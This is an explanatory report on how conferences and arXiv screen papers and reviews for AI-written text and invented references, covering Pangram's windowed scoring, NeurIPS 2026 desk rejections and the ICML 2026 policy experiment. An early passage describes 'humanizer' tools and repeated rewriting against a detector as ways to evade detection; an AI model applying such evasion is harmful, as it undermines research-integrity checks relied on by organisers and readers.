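Reviewers can also try to avoid detection with a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human. Saha and colleagues ran generated reviews through one. Pangram then labelled 44.6% of them as AI and 48.2% as mixed, so organisers enforcing a ban would still have caught 92.8%. The three open-source detectors caught none. GPTZero caught 86.7%, but the humanizer also raised the share of polished reviews it labelled as AI from 3.0% to 65.6%, so an honest reviewer who used one for fear of a false accusation would have made that accusation much more likely.

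The researchers warn that a ban deprives reviewers of useful help, and that enforcing it mainly catches careless people while determined ones learn to hide their LLM use better. Someone who repeatedly rewrites a generated review and checks it against a detector would probably evade detection better than someone who runs it through a humanizer once. But allowing limited use instead leaves organisers with a rule that is hard to enforce and that many people break. In the anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 36.5% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported at least one forbidden use.

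### What the 21% figure measures

Saha and colleagues argue that Pangram's estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-generated probably includes many reviews to which people contributed substantially. Their test supports this, but Pangram mislabelled only 3.1% of polished reviews as AI, which explains little of the estimate. Even if reviewers had carefully polished every review that an LLM didn't generate, about 19% of all reviews would still have to be generated for the total to reach 21%.

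Reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's notes could account for much more of the 21%, because Pangram labelled 92.6% of such reviews as AI. At ICML 2026, 23% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported using an LLM to turn notes into prose. If ICLR's reviewers did this nearly as often, these reviews could make up a large part of the 21%. Nobody knows how many did, or whether their notes contained a full assessment or a few words.

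The figure also doesn't measure how many reviewers broke the rules. ICLR's published rules didn't explicitly forbid generating a review, although Saha and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that permitted only polishing, and Emi considered a fully generated review a likely breach of the Code of Ethics. To count violations, Pangram would have needed to know which reviewers had failed to disclose their LLM use, exposed a confidential paper, or submitted false claims.

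A different kind of detector gives a much lower estimate. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, compare the points a review makes, as well as its wording, with reviews of the same paper that several LLMs have written. LLMs tend to make similar criticisms of a paper, while people make more varied ones, and polishing mostly leaves that variety intact. On the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026, Sem-Detect and EditLens produced these results:

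| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a person | 44% | 34% |

Sem-Detect's 5% estimate for generated reviews is probably too low. It detected 91% of generated reviews in its main test but only about two thirds when they came from LLMs it wasn't trained on, and it tends to label uncertain cases as refined. Its 61% estimate for refined reviews is probably too high, because it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as refined in the main test. Duarte and colleagues don't know how the ICLR reviewers wrote their reviews, so they don't say which detector is right.

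Comparing the points made in reviews doesn't yet make a polishing-only rule safe to enforce. Sem-Detect wrongly labelled up to 3.5% of LLM-polished human reviews as AI-generated, about the same rate as Pangram and GPTZero in the Saha test. Duarte and colleagues recommend using Sem-Detect as one signal among several. They also expect it to become less useful if LLMs start making original criticisms, because it depends on people having more varied ideas than LLMs.

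## Screening papers for AI-written text at NeurIPS 2026

In June 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 papers, mainly because Pangram's detector had flagged most of their text as AI-generated. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove that they had followed the track's rule on AI. ICLR had used detectors on reviews only to show area chairs which reviews to check more closely, but the NeurIPS chairs treated a high enough score as sufficient grounds for desk rejection.

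### Why position papers had a stricter rule

A position paper argues for a view about what researchers should do, and its authors may rely on reasoning alone. In its call for these papers, NeurIPS let authors use AI in their research, but the final text had to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". On submission, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Those who broke it could lose every paper they had submitted to the track. NeurIPS also warned that the main track had a different policy. In 2025, that track had let authors use any suitable tool.

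The chairs explained their reasons in a blog post on 2 June. They argued that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. Even when the text is sound, it is unclear who deserves credit for it. The chairs accepted that some authors verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas, but readers can't tell these authors from careless ones. The chairs did not want to rely on authors' declarations because so many submissions appeared to break the rule.

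These reasons apply to any paper but are strongest for position papers, where the argument is the whole contribution and there may be no experiment to check it against. The track was also short of dependable reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) reported that around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive in the track's first year, which delayed decisions and created a huge need for emergency reviewers.

### How Pangram scores a paper

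Pangram calculates a paper's score in three steps:

1. It cuts the text into windows of about 250 to 350 words.
2. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if the probability is above 0.75.
3. It works out the percentage of windows that it has flagged.

A paper of 6,000 words has about 20 windows, so if Pangram flags 18 of them, the paper scores 90%. A flagged window can include sentences that a person wrote, so this score doesn't mean that an LLM wrote 90% of the words. A paper can score 100% even if its authors wrote part of every page.

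With these default windows, 273 of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a short AI-written passage could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. They also had ChatGPT generate ten position papers to find out how much AI text the smaller windows would miss.

| Window size | Average score of the ten generated papers | Generated papers scoring at least 90% | Submissions scoring at least 90% | Submissions scoring 100% |
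|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| About 50 words | 62% | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |

The chairs chose the 100-word windows. With these windows, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Three of the ten generated papers also fell below 90%, so part of the drop is probably due to the detector having less evidence in a shorter text. But if all the submissions that originally scored at least 90% had resembled the generated papers, about 30% of submissions (70% of 42.7%) would still have scored that high. Most of the papers that fell below 90% therefore probably mixed human and AI writing.

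The 90% threshold favoured authors. Papers that ChatGPT had written entirely scored only 91% on average, so some of them would escape automatic rejection.

### Comparison with other venues and years

The chairs were surprised by how many papers scored 100%, and ran Pangram with its default windows on papers from other venues and years.

| Papers | Scored 100% | Scored at least 90% | Scored at least 50% | Papers checked |
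|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |

FAccT's papers resemble many position papers in style and content, and those from 2022 predate ChatGPT. All 159 of the 2022 papers scored below 50%, so scholarly argument alone doesn't seem to trigger the detector. But with a sample of that size, the true share of such papers that would score 50% or more could be as high as about 2%. The 2025 FAccT papers are a weaker comparison because they had all passed peer review, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions.

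The NeurIPS datasets track is the fairest comparison for 2026 because its authors submitted to the same conference in the same year. AI writing had increased there too, but position papers were still 13 times as likely to score 100%. The position paper chairs concluded that something specific to their track was partly responsible. One possible reason is that an LLM can produce a complete position paper without anyone running an experiment. The position paper track had also grown since 2025, when NeurIPS reported nearly 700 initial submissions.

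### Tests on ten passages

The comparison with older papers couldn't show how Pangram treats the copy-editing that the rule allowed. To test this, the chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, alter the passages in various ways:

- Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permissible.
- Heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, translation, and several rounds of alternating human and AI edits were borderline but permissible.
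- Generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing its claims or reasoning, writing an original passage, and lightly editing an AI-written one were clearly impermissible.

Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses but none of the permissible ones, even where the wording had changed substantially. The chairs also cut the passages short and had the LLM complete them. Pangram never flagged a passage of which the LLM had written 20% or less.

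Ten passages are too few to establish a low error rate. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, Pangram had labelled 3.1% of LLM-polished reviews as AI. At that rate, ten polished passages would all pass about 73% of the time. The choice of model may also have reduced errors, since errors in the same experiment were far less common on text polished by GPT-5 than by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chairs acknowledged the small sample but thought the results suggested that papers with very high scores had broken the rule.

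### Which papers the chairs rejected

The chairs combined the scores from 100-word windows with authors' declarations and their other submissions.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejected | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
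| Rejected | At least 50% | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

The first three rows add up to the 178 rejections, or 18.4% of submissions. The 123 papers in the last row make up another 12.7%.

The 77 papers in the first row seem inconsistent with the 12.7% of submissions that scored at least 90% with these windows, which would be about 123 papers. The chairs didn't explain the difference. They may have counted the other 46 in the second and third rows, whose lower thresholds those papers would also have met.

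Suppose a student and her supervisor submit a 6,000-word position paper, which has about 60 windows of 100 words. Pangram flags 51 of them, so the paper scores 85%. The authors declared that they used an LLM for copy-editing, and neither has another submission. The chairs ask them for evidence.

If Pangram had flagged 55 windows, the score would have been 92% and the chairs would have rejected the paper. They would also have rejected it at 85% if the supervisor had been a co-author of another desk-rejected paper. With 36 flagged windows, or 60%, the paper would have gone to reviewers because the authors had declared their LLM use. If they had left the declaration blank, the chairs would have rejected it.

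The last case was common. With 100-word windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 604 papers, scored at least 50%. The chairs acted against 301, so about 300 papers continued even though Pangram had flagged at least half of their windows. Nearly all of their authors must have declared some use of AI, since their papers would otherwise have fallen under the third row. The screen was lenient towards authors who admitted using AI, even if they described that use inaccurately.

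Authors who truthfully declared no AI use had less protection than those who declared some. If Pangram wrongly flagged half of such an author's paper, the chairs rejected it with no ordinary right of appeal, while an author who had declared AI use could still submit evidence if the paper scored 85%. The results for FAccT 2022 suggest that such errors are rare, but when they happen, the author's correct declaration counts as evidence against them.

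### Version histories and appeals

The 123 papers' authors had until 15 June, 13 days after the blog post, to provide evidence or withdraw. They had to give the chairs a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, and identify three versions:

1. one from before they used AI, showing that they had already developed the substance of the paper
2. one from immediately after the most substantive AI edits
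3. the paper as submitted.

They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had then checked the text. For the student and her supervisor, the first version might be a rough draft containing every argument, and the second might be the same draft with smoother sentences. If the second version contained a new objection and a reply to it, the LLM would have done more than copy-edit.

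Comparing versions of a paper addresses who supplied the ideas, which a detector can't determine. But the call for papers had asked authors only for a declaration and an attestation. It hadn't told them to keep drafts, so someone who wrote offline and overwrote each version could have followed the rule and had nothing to send. Authors who hadn't used AI had no version from just after using it. The chairs said they might consider "well-motivated equivalents", which could have covered both cases.

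The chairs said that authors could not appeal a standard desk rejection "under standard circumstances", which ruled out appeals for the 178 rejected papers. This conflicts with Pangram's own advice. The Science and Technology Daily journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* that the company recommends considering drafts, notes and revision histories in academic integrity cases, and not relying on the score alone.

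The chairs do not appear to have published how many authors sent evidence or how many papers they reinstated. Those figures would be the best available check on the screen. The rejections just above 90% would look doubtful if most authors in the 80% to 90% band had produced convincing histories, and better supported if most had withdrawn their papers.

The chairs justified placing the burden of proof on authors by arguing that the research community should not have to do the work of drawing fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible users of AI. They said that authors who use AI extensively should document their work, and they expected such records to become standard in future years. Requiring these records is reasonable if a conference announces the requirement before authors start writing.

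### False positives in whole papers

There is strong evidence that Pangram rarely flags text written entirely by humans. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the audit that Chicago Booth described, found a false positive rate near zero. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that version 3.3.2, which NeurIPS used, labelled one of 5,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT as AI-generated.

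Authors who had an LLM polish their own writing are the harder case, because the rule allowed this kind of editing. Saha and colleagues pointed out that the 3.1% error rate they reported for polished reviews is roughly per window, while the chairs rejected a paper only if Pangram had flagged at least half of its windows.

If errors in different windows were independent, wrongful rejections would almost never happen. Even in a very short paper with ten windows, the chance of five or more errors would be about 6 in a million. But the author's style and that of the LLM that polished the paper run through the whole text, so an error in one window may make errors in the others more likely. In the extreme case, Pangram would flag either all of a polished paper or none of it. The error rate per paper would then be 3.1%, or about 30 papers if every submission had been polished. Saha and colleagues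 had no evidence on how strongly the errors are related, so they advised against applying their rate to whole papers in either direction. They thought their findings could be consistent with the chairs' decisions, especially given the smaller windows and the use of declarations.

One case suggests that the errors can be strongly related. 张 describes how the journal Nature tested an article by Elena Vicario, the head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario said that the ideas and first draft were her own, that an AI tool had only polished the text, and that people had edited it afterwards. An older version of Pangram scored the article at 100%, and its successor, Pangram 4, scored it at 96%. If the errors were unrelated, a polished article of any length should almost never score so high. The evidence is a single article and Vicario's own account of writing it, but the AI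 use she described is roughly the kind that the NeurIPS rule permitted.

### Other submissions and non-native writers

For the 79 papers in the second row of the decision table, authors lost the chance to provide evidence partly because of their other submissions to the track. The chairs called patterns across submissions supporting evidence and said that large numbers of solo-authored papers warranted more scrutiny. This information is relevant, since an author who has broken a rule once is more likely to have broken it again, but it is a poor reason to refuse an appeal. A co-author with no connection to the other rejected paper might have had a complete version history for this one.

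张 reports that detectors more often flag writing by non-native English speakers after an LLM has translated or polished it, although Pangram's newer version has reduced the problem. The NeurIPS chairs, who counted translation as borderline permissible, in effect answer this concern with the test in which Pangram flagged none of the translated passages. But those passages came from published English papers, so the test doesn't show whether Pangram would flag a draft written in Chinese and translated by an LLM. The chairs didn't publish rejection rates by country or first language.

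### Whether a flag justifies rejection

*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind this kind of screening in a simple model with three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the ideas and the writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A conference that cares about who controlled the ideas wants to reject only Type B.

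Let p be each type's share of submissions, α the chance that the detector flags human writing and β the chance that it flags AI writing. The probability that a flagged paper comes from a Type B author is:

β × p(B) ÷ [α × p(A) + β × p(B) + β × p(C)]

Because α is tiny and β is close to 1, this is almost exactly p(B) ÷ [p(B) + p(C)], so it depends almost entirely on how many authors are Type B and Type C. If 40% of submissions are Type B and 20% are Type C, two thirds of flagged papers come from Type B authors. A conference that considers rejecting a good paper twice as bad as accepting a bad one should reject flagged papers only if this share is above two thirds, so this example is exactly on the borderline. If Type C rose to 25% and Type A fell by the same amount, the share would fall to 62%, and a flag alone would not justify rejection.

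Nobody knows the true shares, and Jessica offered these numbers only as an illustration. The model counts Type C rejections as mistakes, although the NeurIPS rule prohibited Type C papers too. It is therefore more useful for judging whether the rule was wise than whether the chairs applied it correctly. One reader commented that Type C papers should also be rejected unless the authors explain at the start what the AI wrote. The model omits authors who write their own papers and have an LLM polish them, and α is probably higher for them than for people who use no AI.

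Jessica thought the flood of questionable papers was a bigger threat to science at the time than discouraging AI writing. But she warned that screening gives authors a reason to work on evading the detector, which does not improve their research.

A detector can also become outdated between conferences. Nakajima and Mizuno found that the detector version NeurIPS used missed most abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released after the position paper deadline. They also trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by 23 LLM versions, including Muse-Glimmer. Running a separate detector for each LLM version caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single detector for all 23 wrongly flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. A conference that reuses the NeurIPS thresholds would need to test them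 again on the LLMs its authors are using by then.

### The workshop on mechanistic interpretability

The program chairs of an ICML 2026 workshop scored their submissions with the same version of Pangram but gave the results less weight. The workshop covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The chairs, all specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims.

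Before review, the chairs used Pangram to find abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and a second automated check to find invented references. One of the chairs then looked at every flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 papers, or 7%, only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious invented references. This let readable papers that an LLM had written up go to review, but many weak ones also reached reviewers, who frequently complained about the time they spent on them.

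Those papers went through review, so the workshop could compare Pangram's scores with reviewers' judgements, which NeurIPS couldn't do for the papers it rejected. Over 90% of the papers in the workshop's highest tier, spotlights, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Heavily flagged papers had a much lower acceptance rate. AI prose therefore seems to be a useful sign of weak work in this field, though some reviewers may have marked papers down because they recognised the style.

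The results also partly support the NeurIPS chairs' suspicion of authors with many solo papers. Solo papers rose from 9% of the workshop's submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six submissions. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors both had higher Pangram scores than average. This justifies a closer look at such papers but doesn't show that any particular one broke a rule.

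Reviewers' own use of LLMs made weak papers harder to filter out. Pangram flagged 17% of the workshop's 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers, the chairs could compare reviews that appeared fully AI-generated with ones that appeared fully human-written. Recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-generated reviews. The sample is small, but it suggests that conferences will accept more AI-written papers if reviewers delegate their work to LLMs.

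## Checking papers for references that do not exist

Authors can dispute a detector's score more easily than they can explain away a reference to a publication that doesn't exist. Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that a cited article appears in no journal, conference proceedings or database, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an LLM wrote the sentence containing the citation. ICLR therefore rejected papers for invented references (often called hallucinated references) even though it let authors have an LLM write their text.

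### How invented references get into papers

An LLM that answers without looking anything up picks likely words, so it can produce a plausible surname, title and journal whether or not the article exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which LLMs invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Search tools built for researchers, such as Elicit and Consensus, almost never invent references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references and explains that these tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, not the LLM, to verify each citation.

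Authors can also end up with an incorrect reference to a paper they have read. Many keep their references in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for details such as the authors, title and year. The NeurIPS board told Fortune that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a paper and asked it for the BibTeX entry, in which case the LLM may fill in the missing fields incorrectly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong details.

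Zhao and colleagues checked whether 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections matched real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since LLMs came into use. They estimated that the four collections would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. On arXiv, the share of references that were invented had reached 0.39% by August. Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, so a reviewer who looks up a handful of references will usually find nothing wrong.

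### How ICLR checked its submissions

In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR describes a check with five steps:

1. Software extracted the references from a submission.
2. It compared them with several bibliographic databases and searched the web for them.
3. Area chairs reviewed the references that the software had flagged.
4. The program chairs checked all the flagged references again by hand.
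5. They desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and gave authors a way to appeal.

At least three people looked at each flagged paper because the software made many mistakes. For example, if authors cite a Chinese article by an English translation of its title, a search for that title may find nothing. The program chairs also counted real publications with "egregiously incorrect" details, but they didn't say how many details had to be wrong.

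In total, ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions (4%) for violations of procedure or content. The chairs said that invented references partly explained why the rate was higher than in past years, but they published no separate count of these cases and no figures on appeals. An author wrongly accused of inventing a reference could refute the charge by sending a link to the publication, whereas authors whose papers NeurIPS rejected because of their Pangram scores had no such proof.

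### GPTZero's two searches

In December 2025, while ICLR was still reviewing, GPTZero ran its Hallucination Check software on 300 of the submissions. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the software flagged 90 papers, and that people confirmed at least one invented reference in 50 of them. If those 300 papers were typical, about 3,250 of ICLR's submissions contained an invented reference, more than four times the number it desk-rejected for any reason. But GPTZero didn't explain how it chose the 300, and it predicted only that it would find hundreds of such papers. ICLR may also have required worse errors before rejecting a paper, and some papers with invented references may have been among the 5,042 submissions that were withdrawn.

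Most of the 50 papers with false references would probably have been rejected anyway, since only four had average ratings of 6 or more out of 10. Esau and colleagues emphasise that some averaged 8, but only two did. They also emphasise that each paper had three to five reviewers, most of whom missed the false references.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and reported the errors it found in January 2026. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 confirmed hallucinations in 53 papers, or about 1% of those scanned. (Elsewhere they give the number of papers as 51.) One paper had more than a dozen. Some references had absurd author names, such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 as total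 fabrications.

The other third are harder to judge, partly because GPTZero changed its definition. For ICLR, it counted references that seemed AI-generated and seemed to combine or paraphrase details of real sources, but not those whose title and authors clearly matched a real source. For NeurIPS, it also counted references that added authors to a real paper or left some out. In both searches it tried to exclude errors that a person could plausibly make, such as misspellings. But a careless person editing a bibliography could have made at least two of the mistakes on the NeurIPS list. One reference has the right title but omits two of the authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. Another combines one real paper's title with another's authors, year and conference.

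GPTZero sells the software and ends both posts by inviting readers to try it. The company says the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but describes no test behind that figure. Its commercial interest matters less for the individual cases, because it published them and anyone can look them up.

The ICLR search apparently brought GPTZero work. Its chief executive told Fortune that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions, and a co-founder said it was already checking all 20,000 papers submitted for 2026, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. ICLR program chair Colin Raffel told BetaKit that the conference was still flagging and desk-rejecting papers that broke the rules. NeurIPS's board responded more mildly, with the BibTeX explanation and a promise to keep developing its review process,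 although NeurIPS's policy allowed the conference to reject a paper or revoke its acceptance over references that do not exist, according to Shmatko and colleagues.

### How often a flag is right

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) measured how many software flags are confirmed when a person checks them. They ran their own software on 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. The software flagged only 0.55% of the references, but an average paper has about 42 references, so 16.5% of the papers had at least one flag. The researchers then searched for the flagged publications by hand.

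| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invented reference | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

If a conference had used this software to reject every flagged paper, nine out of ten rejections would have been mistakes. If it had rejected only papers with four or more flags, it would have been wrong about 18 of 77 papers and would have missed 80% of the papers with invented references. GPTZero's flags at ICLR were more reliable, but its staff still cleared 40 of the 90 papers.

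The confirmed cases rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025, including 3.7% of all papers at EMNLP 2025. These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the language-processing conferences.

Databases can also contain false entries. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper, supposedly from ACL 2024, that doesn't exist, and other papers had already cited it. An author could copy that entry and cite an invented paper without using an LLM. Copied references can also get past a check. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference would have passed if enough people had copied it. They found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

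### arXiv's one-year ban

Computer scientists usually post their papers on arXiv, often before a conference has reviewed them. On 14 May 2026, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, Dietterich (2026), announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked an LLM's output. Dietterich's examples were invented references and leftover remarks by the LLM, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. After the ban, arXiv would post an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. FlowingData (2026) welcomed the penalty but suggested posting the policy on arXiv's own site and not just on X.

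arXiv's ban is a much heavier penalty than desk rejection, which applies to one paper at one conference. In practice, the ban may be somewhat milder than announced. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year and that only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. The Next Web reported that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

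All co-authors usually share the responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For papers from collaborations of thousands, as in particle physics, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and punish the person at fault. A machine learning paper with five authors gets no such exception, even if only one of them worked on the bibliography.

arXiv chooses which papers to scrutinise partly with a standard AI-text detector, and Dietterich conceded that the process could be biased. This loses some of the advantage of checking references. A false reference in a paper that sounds human may go unnoticed unless a reader complains, while an author whose prose resembles an LLM's is more likely to have every reference examined.

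The number of cases is another problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 3,350 invented references appeared on arXiv in August 2025, and that 79% of those submitted got past its moderators. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of cases and answer the appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others have little reason to check their references.

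### Whether one false reference should sink a paper

Dietterich justifies the ban by arguing that if authors haven't checked an LLM's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. In an interview with Nature, Dietterich asked what else such authors had left unchecked if they hadn't verified something so simple.

ACL was similarly strict in 2026. Its reviewers had already noticed many invented references, which led to desk rejections. The program chairs then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, had people review every flag, and found over 100 more papers with references to non-existent work. They rejected all of them, whether a person or an LLM had invented the reference, and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

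Sakai and colleagues had argued against this in January. They wrote that reviewers accepted these papers for their contributions, and that ACL lets authors publish corrections. They proposed giving authors software to check references before submission, and usually asking only for a correction if a paper has just a few false references. One case on GPTZero's NeurIPS list supports them. AutoSciDACT replied that its reference had gone wrong when it was generated, and supplied the real paper it had meant to cite.

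An invented reference shows that the authors didn't consult the original source before submitting, as Sakai and colleagues accept. It also tends to accompany other problems. By August 2025, the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. That is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper closely, but reviewers had already examined the ACL papers and recommended them. How much the error matters should also depend on what the reference is for. A proof that relies on a theorem from a nonexistent paper has a gap, but authors can delete a false reference from a list of loosely related methods without affecting any result. ICLR, arXiv and ACL don't make this distinction in their announcements.

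Strict penalties also fall mostly on newcomers. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. If an otherwise sound paper has one or two false references, correcting them seems better than imposing a strict penalty, at least until conferences offer authors a free check before the deadline. Authors would then have little excuse for false references. But those who rely on an LLM for everything could also use the check to fix their references and leave the rest of the paper unchecked, so a clean bibliography would be weaker evidence that they had been careful.

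### False citations of real papers

An accurate reference can still mislead if the cited paper doesn't support the claim. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, counts these as hallucinated citations too. A database search can't find them, so someone has to read the cited paper and compare it with the claim, which takes far longer than looking up a title. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references, and say that reliable ways to detect it are still in development. The search tools that Tay tested retrieve real papers, but authors who rely on these tools may still cite the papers for claims they don't support.

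## Whether the ICML 2026 rules changed reviewing

Between January and April 2026, ICML's organisers randomly assigned some papers and some reviewers to one of the conference's two reviewing policies. In September, Kim and colleagues reported that the policy had made almost no difference to papers' scores or to which papers ICML accepted. Reviewers used LLMs less when their policy forbade it, but many still used them.

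### Two random assignments

Of the papers whose authors had allowed limited LLM use, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the no-LLM policy and left 15,191 under limited use. Because the assignment was random, the papers in the two groups should have been about equally good.

The papers left under limited use had some reviewers who could use an LLM and some who could not. Those who could wrote about 34,000 of the roughly 58,000 reviews of these papers, or nearly 60%. They wrote none of the reviews of the papers that the organisers had moved.

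The organisers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the no-LLM policy and 912 to limited use. They included only reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed limited use. For the 940 papers with at least one review from each group, Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers couldn't affect the result.

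Comparing reviewers isolates the effect of the rule better than comparing papers. Moving a paper to the no-LLM policy also changed who could review it, because reviewers who preferred limited use were no longer available. A difference between the two groups of papers could therefore come from the rule or from the reviewers.

### Effects on decisions, scores and reviews

The table shows both comparisons as differences, limited use minus no-LLM, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For the papers' acceptance, scores and confidence, the intervals come from a standard calculation on the published figures.

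| Outcome | Papers moved to no-LLM | Papers left under limited use | Difference between papers | Difference between reviewers of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) | Not applicable |
| Mean score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
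| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chairs' quality rating | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The scores are extremely close. Before the conference, ICML had promised that the program chairs would compensate if reviewers under one policy scored systematically higher or lower, and these results suggest they had nothing to correct. The estimate for acceptance is less precise. The data are consistent with a true difference of two percentage points, which would be several hundred papers at a conference of ICML's size.

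Some reviewers of limited-use papers worked under limited use and others didn't, but this mixture doesn't seem to have hidden a large effect. Kim and colleagues sorted 12,297 limited-use papers with exactly four reviewers by how many of the four worked under limited use, from none to all. Outcomes were similar across these groups.

### Longer reviews and higher ratings

Area chairs rated each review from 0 to 6. Because some chairs are more generous than others, the researchers measured each rating in standard deviations from the chair's own average. Reviews of papers under limited use were rated 0.08 standard deviations higher, a small difference.

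Their reviews were also about 7% (roughly 40 words) longer, and people tend to rate longer reviews higher even when the extra words are useless. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, an experiment at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly gave 458 reviewers and area chairs either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The evaluators also thought the padded reviews covered the paper more fully, though the padding added no new assessment of it.

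At ICML, each extra 1,000 characters in a review was associated with a rating 0.20 higher from area chairs. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings between the policies fell from 0.08 to 0.04. Area chairs may have been rewarding padding, but longer reviews may also contain more useful comments, and an LLM asked to polish a review could add either.

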